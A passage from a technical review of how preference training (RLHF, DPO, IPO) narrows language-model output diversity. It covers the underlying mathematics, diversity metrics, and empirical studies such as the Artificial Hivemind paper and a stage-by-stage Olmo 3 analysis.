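The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

### From votes to odds

If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry formula sets the reward gap between the two answers at $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Putting that gap into the last equation gives a result that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove for both RLHF and DPO:

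$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training raises the population's odds to the power $1/\beta$. Slocum and colleagues say $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100.

The table shows how often the best model gives the more popular of two answers when the starting model gives both equally often. The right-hand columns use the population-probability reward, with each answer compared only with the other.

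| People who prefer the leading answer | Bradley-Terry reward, β = 0.1 | Bradley-Terry reward, β = 0.01 | Population-probability reward, β = 0.1 | Population-probability reward, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% | 55.0% | 88.1% |
| 55% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 99.75% | over 99.9999% |

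The starting model's probabilities can offset this, but only when the vote is close. With a 55–45 split and $\beta = 0.1$, the two answers end up equally likely if the less popular one started out about 7 times as likely as the other. With an 80–20 split, it would have to start out about a million times as likely.

The answer that becomes nearly certain need not be the one a majority prefers. In the earlier example about quitting a job to write a novel, the balanced answer had a fitted reward of 0.71 against 0 for the blunt answer, although 51% of people preferred the blunt one. If both answers start out equally likely, the best model at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the balanced answer 99.9% of the time. The three summary lengths had much closer scores, so the medium summary's share rises only from a third to a little under 40% at $\beta = 0.1$, though it reaches well over half at $\beta = 0.01$.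 So unless the penalty is weak, the summary example gives little support to the complaint that pooling promotes mediocrity.

Slocum and colleagues extend their result to wording. They argue that even if people barely care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, the best model will use one of them nearly all the time. This is true at the lower end of their range for $\beta$, where a 51–49 preference becomes 98%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same preference becomes only 60%, which would not explain a model that always picked the same word.

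With the Bradley-Terry reward, setting $\beta = 1$ and starting from a model equally likely to give each answer would reproduce the population's split exactly. Developers can't simply choose that value, because $\beta$ controls two things at once. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy, which is large when the new model writes things the starting model rarely wrote, minus the new model's entropy, a measure of its variety. A higher $\beta$ therefore rewards variety but also ties the model more closely to the starting model, including what it did badly. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for lost variety because one number controls both effects, even though removing the penalty altogether would reduce variety further. Their Soft Preference Learning, like the related proposal of preference matching, changes the objective so that the model can give answers in proportion to people's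 preferences.

### Why a bounded reward sharpens less

With a population-probability reward, the reward gap between two answers is $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$, and the best model multiplies the starting odds by $e^{(2p-1)/\beta}$. The gap is at most 1, so at $\beta = 0.1$ even a unanimous preference multiplies the odds by only $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The Bradley-Terry gap has no upper limit. It is 1.4 when 80% agree, 4.6 when 99% agree, and infinite when everyone does.

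The choice of reward matters less near an even split. A 55–45 vote gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.2 and a population-probability gap of 0.1, so changing the reward has about the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A developer who then halved $\beta$ to strengthen the effect of training would undo the change. Bounding the reward mainly helps with lopsided votes. These are common in preference data, but that is because so few people judge each pair.

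This was why Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues devised identity preference optimisation (IPO). If the data record a unanimous preference, Bradley-Terry calls for an infinite gap and the KL penalty has no effect at any $\beta$. Three raters drawn from a population split 80–20 will all choose the majority's answer about half the time, and a single rater is always unanimous. IPO replaces DPO's loss with

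$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h(y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $h$ is how far training has moved the log-odds of the winner over the loser. DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, whereas IPO's is lowest at a fixed value of $h$ (5 when $\beta = 0.1$). Raters who disagree pull $h$ in opposite directions, so it settles at $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With an 80–20 split, the model gives the popular answer 95% of the time. This is lower than the 99.75% in the table because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also include each answer's comparison with itself, which counts as a tie and halves the gap between the two answers' win rates.

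Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three possible answers. With one recorded comparison per pair and a clear overall winner, DPO learned to give the winner every time, whatever the value of $\beta$, while IPO kept some variety when $\beta$ was large. DPO also drove the probability of any answer without a recorded win to zero. They expect this to be common in real data, where many answers appear in only one or two comparisons. Answers preferred by a minority are especially at risk, since an answer that 40% of people prefer to its rival will lose a single comparison 60% of the time.

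RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. Fitting one-sided data perfectly would require infinite scores, which the reward model never reaches, partly because developers regularise it. This imperfect fit lets the KL penalty keep some of its effect, which helps preserve variety.

### Ties and small errors

When two answers have exactly the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the odds between them stay the same as in the starting model at every $\beta$. The best model therefore keeps the starting model's variety among tied answers, but also its unevenness. If the starting model gave one tied answer fifty times as often as another, the best model will too. Exact ties are normal where a program marks answers right or wrong, but rare in approval training, because a reward model returns a decimal number and two different texts almost never get the same one.

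Small errors can therefore decide which answer everyone gets. If people are evenly divided between two answers but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 too high, as though 55% of people preferred it, the best model at $\beta = 0.1$ gives that answer 88% of the time. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect it. But the raw rewards make the better answer ten times as likely, relative to the starting model, at $\beta = 1$ and ten billion times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. Using the logarithm of the win rate as the reward instead reduces the tenfold increase at $\beta = 1$ to a 1% increase.

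Halpern and colleagues likewise conclude that flaws in how the score combines people's preferences can look minor in the reward model but become large in the finished assistant. The near-copies and uneven candidate sets described in the previous section cause such flaws. Because everybody uses an assistant trained with the same reward model, these errors don't average out across users.

### Where the narrowing comes from

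In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that losing variety is the correct solution to the problem developers set, not a defect of imperfect training. With a weak penalty and varied rewards, $\pi^*$ itself has a single peak, and unlimited computing power would only bring the model closer to it. In their example, a reward gap of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.001$, a setting they describe as common, makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as its rival. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, a weak penalty concentrated the model on the highest-scoring one. A stronger penalty preserved more of the good answers but also more of the bad ones.

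A more familiar explanation is the direction of the divergence. As the derivation above shows, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which averages over the model's own answers. This "reverse" KL heavily penalises giving answers that are rare under $\pi^*$ but only lightly penalises omitting common ones, so a model may settle on one peak out of several. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains current methods this way. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too inflexible to match its target, and that a flexible enough model can cover all the target's peaks. They also show that penalties using either direction of KL can have varied or narrow solutions. The strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps relative to the starting probabilities matter more than the direction.

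Language models may not be flexible enough for this reply to hold. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks with right and wrong answers, where the ideal model would keep the starting model's full variety of right answers and drop the wrong ones. Models that write one token at a time often can't represent that ideal. The paper predicts that as $\beta$ shrinks, training moves towards models that can be nearly always right, and that these models give almost the same answer every time. The prediction is qualitative, but it explains how variety could disappear even when the ideal model has plenty.

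Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also blame the objective itself, but because of how it drives training. Since average reward weights each answer by its current probability, answers that are already common get bigger updates. In their simplified model, the odds between answers $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

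where $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The common one gets a push of 0.16 and the other only 0.08. Its lead grows although the two are equally good.

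Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, which is a stronger claim than their equation supports. If every answer had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the odds would not change; the drift in the example requires some wrong answers. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which discourages repeating an answer that has grown too common. $\pi^*$ is the point where this penalty balances the push from the reward. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes collapse but say developers must tune it carefully.

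When answers tie on reward, though, uneven updates explain an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues better than the shape of $\pi^*$ does. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. According to the formula for $\pi^*$, the model should have kept its starting odds. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, over a range of penalty strengths, it ended up giving only one of the numbers. That number was usually 1, which the starting model already favoured, but not always, and starting odds that favour 1 can't explain a run that ends on 2.

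In approval training the scores nearly always differ, and in that case both explanations predict a loss of variety. A narrow target is enough to explain the loss, and uneven updates could make it happen sooner.

### How close real training comes

The percentages in the table assume perfect training, and real training stops well before that point. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts from real users with a reward model from the Skywork family. The average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8 with one standard algorithm and to 15.6 with another. Because the rewards for different answers were whole points apart, a perfectly trained model would have given practically the same reply to a prompt every time. Instead, the number of functionally distinct answers per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, which is within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning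 fell by about an eighth, and variety in wording rose.

Developers stop training early, and reward models understate strong preferences. $\beta$ alone is also a poor guide, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and developers often rescale rewards. The table's figures hold for rewards on the original Bradley-Terry scale.

In the formula, each complete text is a separate answer. If the reward model scores every essay in favour of compulsory voting slightly above every essay against it, and otherwise doesn't distinguish between them, the power law applies to the two positions while the wording stays as varied as it was at the start. The sample stories that Slocum and colleagues print from their DPO model partly fit this pattern. Two stories about a doctor and a relative have different plots, but in both the doctor is called Amelia and the relative is her father.

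### Error or a difference of values

Some sharpening is desirable. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF and cite a 37% disagreement rate between its raters. That figure seems to come from comparing raters with researchers, since Korbak and colleagues describe the 63% agreement reported for the dataset that way. Korbak and colleagues also report 68% agreement among raters in another project, close to the figure for InstructGPT's contractors. Either way, about three in ten judgements conflict.

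Suppose that all the disagreement is error, and that each rater picks the truly better answer 63% of the time. A model that reproduced the raters' choices would give the worse answer 37% of the time, which would benefit nobody. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best model gives the better answer 99.5% of the time. Its odds of doing so are $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{10}$. These are also the odds that an answer is better when it leads by ten votes, if raters err independently and both answers were equally likely to be better before the vote.

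If instead nobody made a mistake and 37% of people want a different kind of answer, the data look the same and training produces the same model. Those people then get the answer they prefer once in two hundred tries.

Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF to random noise, and they suggest this is one reason quality fell when they pushed their own method towards proportional answers. In their mathematics tests, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and more varied models overtook it only on hard problems where they had many attempts. A developer could tell careless errors from real disagreement by showing the same pair to the same person twice, since people will often reverse a careless choice but mostly repeat one that reflects a settled preference. Datasets with one label per comparison don't allow this check. A developer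 also normally sets a single $\beta$ for the whole training run, so a value that suits arithmetic and muddled instructions also applies to the few prompts on which people really disagree.

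## How much variety tuned models lose

The theory predicts anything from a slight narrowing to a single answer repeated every time, depending on $\beta$, the gaps between rewards and how long training runs. Researchers test this by sampling a model many times on the same prompt and measuring how much the answers differ. The result depends heavily on what they count as a difference.

### What counts as a different answer

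Suppose a model responds to "Write a metaphor about time" with these four sentences:

- Time is a river.
- Hours flow downstream like water.
- We drift on the current of days.
- Every clock picks your pocket.

The set repeats no words, so its wording is as varied as it could be, but it expresses one idea three times and another once.

Measures of wording count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, usually with a correction for length because longer texts contain more repetition. Measures of meaning mostly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The diversity of a set is 1 minus the average similarity of its pairs. Embeddings would probably put the three river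 sentences close together, but they also reflect topic, length and tone, so the text about the pickpocket would not be far away.

Another way to measure variety uses a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set of answers scores higher when it contains more contradictions and fewer implications. The four metaphors would gain little on this measure because none contradicts another. The measure is more useful for contested questions such as compulsory voting, where two essays can share most of their vocabulary but reach opposite conclusions.

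In *The Vendi Score* (2022), Friedman and Dieng borrowed from ecology the idea of an effective number of different items. They put the similarities between all $n$ answers in a table, divide it by $n$, and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains. If similarity means shared words, the four metaphors score 4. If it means expressing the same idea (1 for yes, 0 for no), the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75.

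Measured variety also depends on whether the answers come from one model or several. Comparing fifty answers from one model shows how much a user could gain by asking again, while comparing one answer from each of fifty models shows how much answers would differ between users of different products. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, neither has any variety, but their users between them see two metaphors. If both draw on the same ten metaphors, each has plenty of variety, but a user who switches models won't find any new ones.

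### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early, careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF with $\beta = 0.05$. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1, which means picking each word with the probability the model gives it.

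GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries as better, but RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike, both in wording and by embedding distance. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference, as would be expected for this task, because sixteen faithful summaries of one post are unlikely to contradict each other.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one for each. The RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's, but the gap suggests a style that persists whatever the post is about. The reward model alone doesn't explain the gap, because using it only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries kept variety across posts as high as the SFT model's, or higher.

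Two of their results fit the theory badly. On general instructions they saw no meaningful loss of variety, which they attribute to measures designed for short texts and to the RLHF model's longer answers. And when they raised the KL penalty, the summaries became less varied, although the formula for the best model predicts the opposite. They don't explain this second result. It may be another sign that real training stops far from that optimum, but a single series of runs on a small model isn't enough to tell. The comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. A later stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3 addresses that question.

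### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, extended the question from one model to more than 70. They started from real questions that people had put to GPT-4 and used another model to pick out about 26,000 that had many acceptable answers. They asked each model 100 of these questions, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 models.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were almost as similar as answers from the same model, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues call this an "Artificial Hivemind".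 In their best-known example, the metaphor about time, answers from 25 models seemed to fall into two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

They did not try to establish the cause. Shared pretraining data, preference tuning and training on other models' text could all contribute.

The study also tested how reward models handle prompts with several good answers. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and 25 judged each of 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed. Jiang and colleagues compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and from language models acting as judges. Model scores followed human ratings less closely when people rated the answers about equally and when raters disagreed.

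Some of that drop would occur with any imperfect scorer, because small errors can change the order of answers whose true ratings barely differ. But these near-ties matter most for variety, because maximising the score magnifies small errors.

### How much of it holds up

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 9,000 metaphors on twelve topics from 15 mostly newer models, and reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

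The two groups appeared because Jiang and colleagues had reduced the embeddings to two dimensions to plot them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation. Three clustering methods, applied to the 43 original models' answers, found from 4 to 44 groups, which mostly shows that a count of clusters means little. A more direct test used a language model to identify each answer's metaphor for time. Of the original answers, 90% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving.

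So the answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which corrects the description but still leaves little variety. In the newer pool, 80.5% of the 750 metaphors for time included a river. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the river's share was 85% and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly fewer than if two metaphors had been equally common. Time shows this lack of variety unusually strongly, though. Measured by the similarity of each model's own answers, it was the least varied of the twelve topics, which also included love, silence and the Internet.

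The baseline was a more serious problem. Answers to unrelated prompts share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how different ideas were identified. The usable range of similarity scores is therefore much narrower than the original comparison suggests. Four answers have a Vendi score of 2.2 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7, and 1.8 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8.

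Answers from the same model were still more alike under the stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of same-model pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share of different-idea pairs that did (20% to 32%). The 61% came from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figure was at least as high with ordinary sampling. The difference is real but hard to interpret, because any pool in which some answers repeat an idea will look more uniform than a set of pairs chosen to contain no repeats. This would also be true of answers written by people.

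The comparison doesn't include people's answers to the same prompts. People might also heavily favour comparing time to a river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, for the finding that even leading models are substantially less diverse than people.

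The last dispute was about how to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues found that the special sampling method barely helped and concluded that developers needed to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the method had never been shown to increase variety, but that rewording the prompt does. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery who avoids clichés, the effective number of dimensions that the embeddings occupied rose by 66% within a model and by 175% in the pool of all models.

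The variety of ideas increased much less. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance. Nobody checked whether the reworded prompts produced good metaphors. Even if they did, users who don't reword their prompts this way would still get the usual answer.

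Jiang and colleagues now word several of these claims more cautiously, describing the two groups as visible regions in a projection and training as one remedy among several. Their original claim still holds in part. A model asked the same open question repeatedly tends to return to one idea, and models from different companies often return to the same one. This is still true of newer models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' pool, the average similarity between a model's own answers was 0.805. The evidence does not show how far this exceeds the repetition among people answering the same prompts, or that preference tuning is the cause.

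### Variety among good answers

Random strings of words are extremely varied and no use to anyone, so some researchers count variety only among acceptable answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do this for tasks where every valid answer is known and equally good. They define diversity as

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid answers and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. A model asked for a random US state that named five states equally often, and never the other 45, would score 5/50, or 0.1.

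In a recent example of this narrowness, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile, when asked to name a random city. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, doesn't solve the problem well. It makes rare valid answers slightly more likely, but much of the extra probability goes to the many unlikely answers that are invalid, and the damage accumulates with every word.

However, tuned models can still produce some of the answers they almost never give. In one experiment, Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two steps of each response to tokens that a judge had marked as leading to sensible answers. Embedding diversity averaged 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary sampling method, although both figures varied a lot between runs.

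In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a stronger objection to the claim that tuned models lose variety. They asked models from the Llama families for 32 programs on each of 108 loosely specified tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if they always produced the same output. A pair earned no credit for variety if both programs were invalid, or if both were valid and the same.

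Measured by embedding distance, preference-tuned models were less varied than supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models by 1.86 standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. When the measure accounted for validity, the preference-tuned models were more varied by 0.77 standard deviations, because far more of their programs worked. Among working programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models, by 1.31 standard deviations, and by 3.12 for models trained with reinforcement learning.

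A tuned model can write more distinct working programs than an SFT model and still be more repetitive. In an invented example, each model writes 32 programs. The SFT model writes 10 that work, 9 of them distinct (90%), while the tuned model writes 25 that work, 15 of them distinct (60%).

Shypula and colleagues found a similar reversal on 100 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini judging both quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models were less varied than SFT models by 2.39 standard deviations on a measure that ignored quality, but more varied by 1.54 on one that included it. For each pair of stories, the second measure multiplies together the quality of each story and how much the two differ. If tuning raises quality from 0.5 to 0.9 and halves the difference from 0.6 to 0.3, the score still rises from 0.15 to 0.24.

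The right measure of variety depends on the purpose. Someone who wants ten usable plots is better off with the tuned model, and Shypula and colleagues are right that raw diversity would mislead that person. But to judge whether tuning makes answers more alike, we should look only at good answers, because a broken program was never a real alternative. The code results support the claim that variety falls among good answers. The study has no separate figure for good stories. Across all stories, wording became more varied after preference tuning, by 1.48 standard deviations, even though the judge found the content more similar.

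### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the variety missing between answers now appears within each answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial questions and on 50 open-ended ones from sources such as online forums. They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of word stems found in both divided by the number found in either, averaged over five answers to each question.

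| Model | Controversial: similarity | Controversial: length (base = 1) | Open-ended: similarity | Open-ended: length (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Llama 2 base, with example answers in the prompt | 0.23 | 5.5 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 11.1 | 0.34 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 2.4 |

The chat model's answers were two to three times as similar to each other as the base model's, but also much longer. To see what was lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a chat answer to an open-ended question covered the content of each of five base answers. Base answers that added something were usually unhelpful, and helpful base answers mostly repeated what the chat answer already included.

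Positions on the controversial questions changed in the same way. The base model usually answered yes or no, and its answer could vary between attempts. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. The paper's title describes this as a shift from distributional pluralism (a range of views spread over many answers) to Overton pluralism (a range of reasonable views within one answer).

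This is a good reply to a contested question, because a reader who asks once learns more from a fair account of both sides than from a one-sided answer chosen at random. But the model's positions have still become more uniform, since everyone now gets the same overview. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most uniform answers of all on the controversial questions, and they were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's. Lake and colleagues checked only whether Llama 2 Chat's answers covered what the base model's did, so their results don't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's shorter answers did too. They caution that they studied only small models and two English datasets, and that they relied on GPT-4 to compare the contents.

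The reply is much weaker for creative requests, because one answer can give the case for and against compulsory voting, but a short story about a bear and a seal has only one plot. A model can instead offer several options, as 132 of the 750 newer responses about time metaphors in Schaeffer and colleagues' pool did. Most of those responses came from five of the fifteen models, and users of the other ten would usually have received a single metaphor, most likely a river.

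## Whether approval causes the loss

Only part of the training that turns a base model into an assistant uses human approval, so the loss of variety has several possible causes. One is training the model to maximise approval pooled across raters. The others are individual raters' conventional tastes, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the removal of wrong answers, which is desirable.

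Each possible cause should produce a different pattern of results. If variety falls because training removes wrong answers, the loss should disappear when researchers count only correct answers. If the example answers cause the loss, variety should fall before the model is trained on any comparisons, and fall further when the examples come from few sources. If the cause is maximising a score, variety should fall at the preference stage. Pooling is the hardest cause to isolate, because the test needs one model trained on many people's judgements and others each trained on one person's. If pooling causes the loss, the single-rater models should differ from one another. If the cause is instead that people share a liking for familiar text, those models should each give a narrow range of answers, and those answers should be similar across models.

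### One base model, three lines of training

The most detailed evidence comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The developers of Olmo 3 released copies of the model from each stage of its training, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these, all with 7 billion parameters. They tested the copies on 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to news summaries, stories and contested questions. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers and measured the distances between the answers' embeddings.

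The copies belong to three lines. Models in the Think line reason before answering, and their SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Models in the Instruct line answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several generations of GPT. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. For the third line, the six RL-Zero models, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

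The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT appears to remove most of the variety, while DPO removes a good deal more in one line and little more in the other. But the imitation in SFT can also restore variety. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That model had kept only 38% of its variety, and a second round of SFT on broader examples raised the level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, though they accept that retraining a collapsed model may have its own dynamics.

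The two lines also end up with nearly the same amount of variety. DPO removed little from the Think model, probably because SFT had left little to remove. The training signal is weak when the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what the model already writes. Where SFT had left more variety, DPO removed more. If the Think model's example answers had been broader, DPO might well have done much of the narrowing instead. A stage-by-stage account therefore attributes the loss to whichever stage narrows the answers first, even if a later stage might have had a similar effect.

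The RL-Zero models stayed varied partly because training changed them so little, so their 93% doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of the loss. They got 49–61% of school mathematics problems right, against 93% for the finished Think model. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, as one would expect when nothing in the training rewarded good stories. Their result also doesn't show what would happen if a developer applied an approval score directly to a base model.

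### Contested questions and stories

For approval training, the results on individual tasks matter more than the averages. Karouzos and colleagues use PRISM to test whether a model settles on one perspective on contested topics. Both lines lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on it, and in the Instruct line, SFT accounts for 65 of those points and DPO for 11. On story prompts, both lines lost 63%, and in the Instruct line, SFT accounts for 49 points and DPO for 9. DPO made its largest cuts on other tasks, including 53 points on one set of news summaries.

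So DPO reduced variety comparatively little on the prompts where sameness is most worrying. It still removed about a third of the variety that SFT had left on PRISM.

The stories did get better, with the judge preferring the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Their vocabulary also became more varied, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. On PRISM, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a range of views or incoherence, and their measures don't show which perspectives disappeared.

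To test whether reasoning before answering itself caused the loss of variety, they also made the Think models answer without it. Variety stayed low on most tasks. Summaries of Reddit posts were an exception, which the paper's discussion omits. Their variety doubled, almost reaching the base model's level, but their quality dropped sharply, so the added variety isn't desirable.

All these figures have limits. The models are small by current standards, and the Think and Instruct lines share a training stage, so they aren't independent experiments. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it reduces the variety of the base model's answers. Sampling the base model at a higher temperature would probably have made the measured loss larger.

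In another family of models, the loss is split more evenly between SFT and DPO. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) follows Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, from base model through SFT to DPO. When answers with similar wording were grouped into clusters, ten answers to the same question formed an average of 9.28 clusters for the base model, 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. The paper names DPO as the main cause because the number of questions on which all ten answers fell into one cluster rose at that stage, from three of 200 (1.5%) to eight (4.0%). That is a change of only five questions, so the average cluster counts are stronger evidence, and they fell by about the same amount at each stage.

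### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the missing variety was wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones.

The share of the drop in diversity that remained among correct answers depended on the task. It was 83% when the prompt set conditions that a program could check, 57–64% in mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two sets of programming problems. Even on the set with under 10%, the Think model's correct solutions were fairly uniform by a measure based on the structure of the programs.

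Repeated sampling helps less when a model's answers are alike. On the school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. It raised the Think model's accuracy by 0.4 points, partly because that model was already right 93% of the time and partly because 16 near-identical solutions provide no independent check. On questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, taking the most common answer did worse than taking a single answer for every model tested.

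Removing errors therefore explains much of the loss for code and less of it for mathematics. This explanation can't be tested the same way on stories or political questions, which have no answer key. But a base model's incoherent story is also a kind of error, so some of the 63% loss on stories must be the removal of incoherence, which readers welcome.

### What the example answers teach

SFT trains a model to make the example answers more probable, so a model that learns them well also picks up their narrow range. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, using stories that begin "Once upon a time". They had a judge model label each story's setting, genre, main character and other features, and measured variety by how widely the labels spread. The more closely a model fitted its SFT data, the less varied its stories were, and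 adding more SFT examples reduced the variety further.

Correlations like these could have other explanations, so the remedy tested by Springer and colleagues is stronger evidence. They annotated the pretraining documents with the topic, the kind of text, the people in it and what happens. During SFT, the model learned to write each example answer from its annotations, but not which annotations to choose. It therefore kept the broad choice of subjects it had learned from pretraining and took only the manner of answering from SFT. On the story test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap with its base model. No preference tuning was involved, so the narrow subject matter of example answers can evidently cause a large loss by itself, though the annotated pretraining may also have contributed to the improvement.

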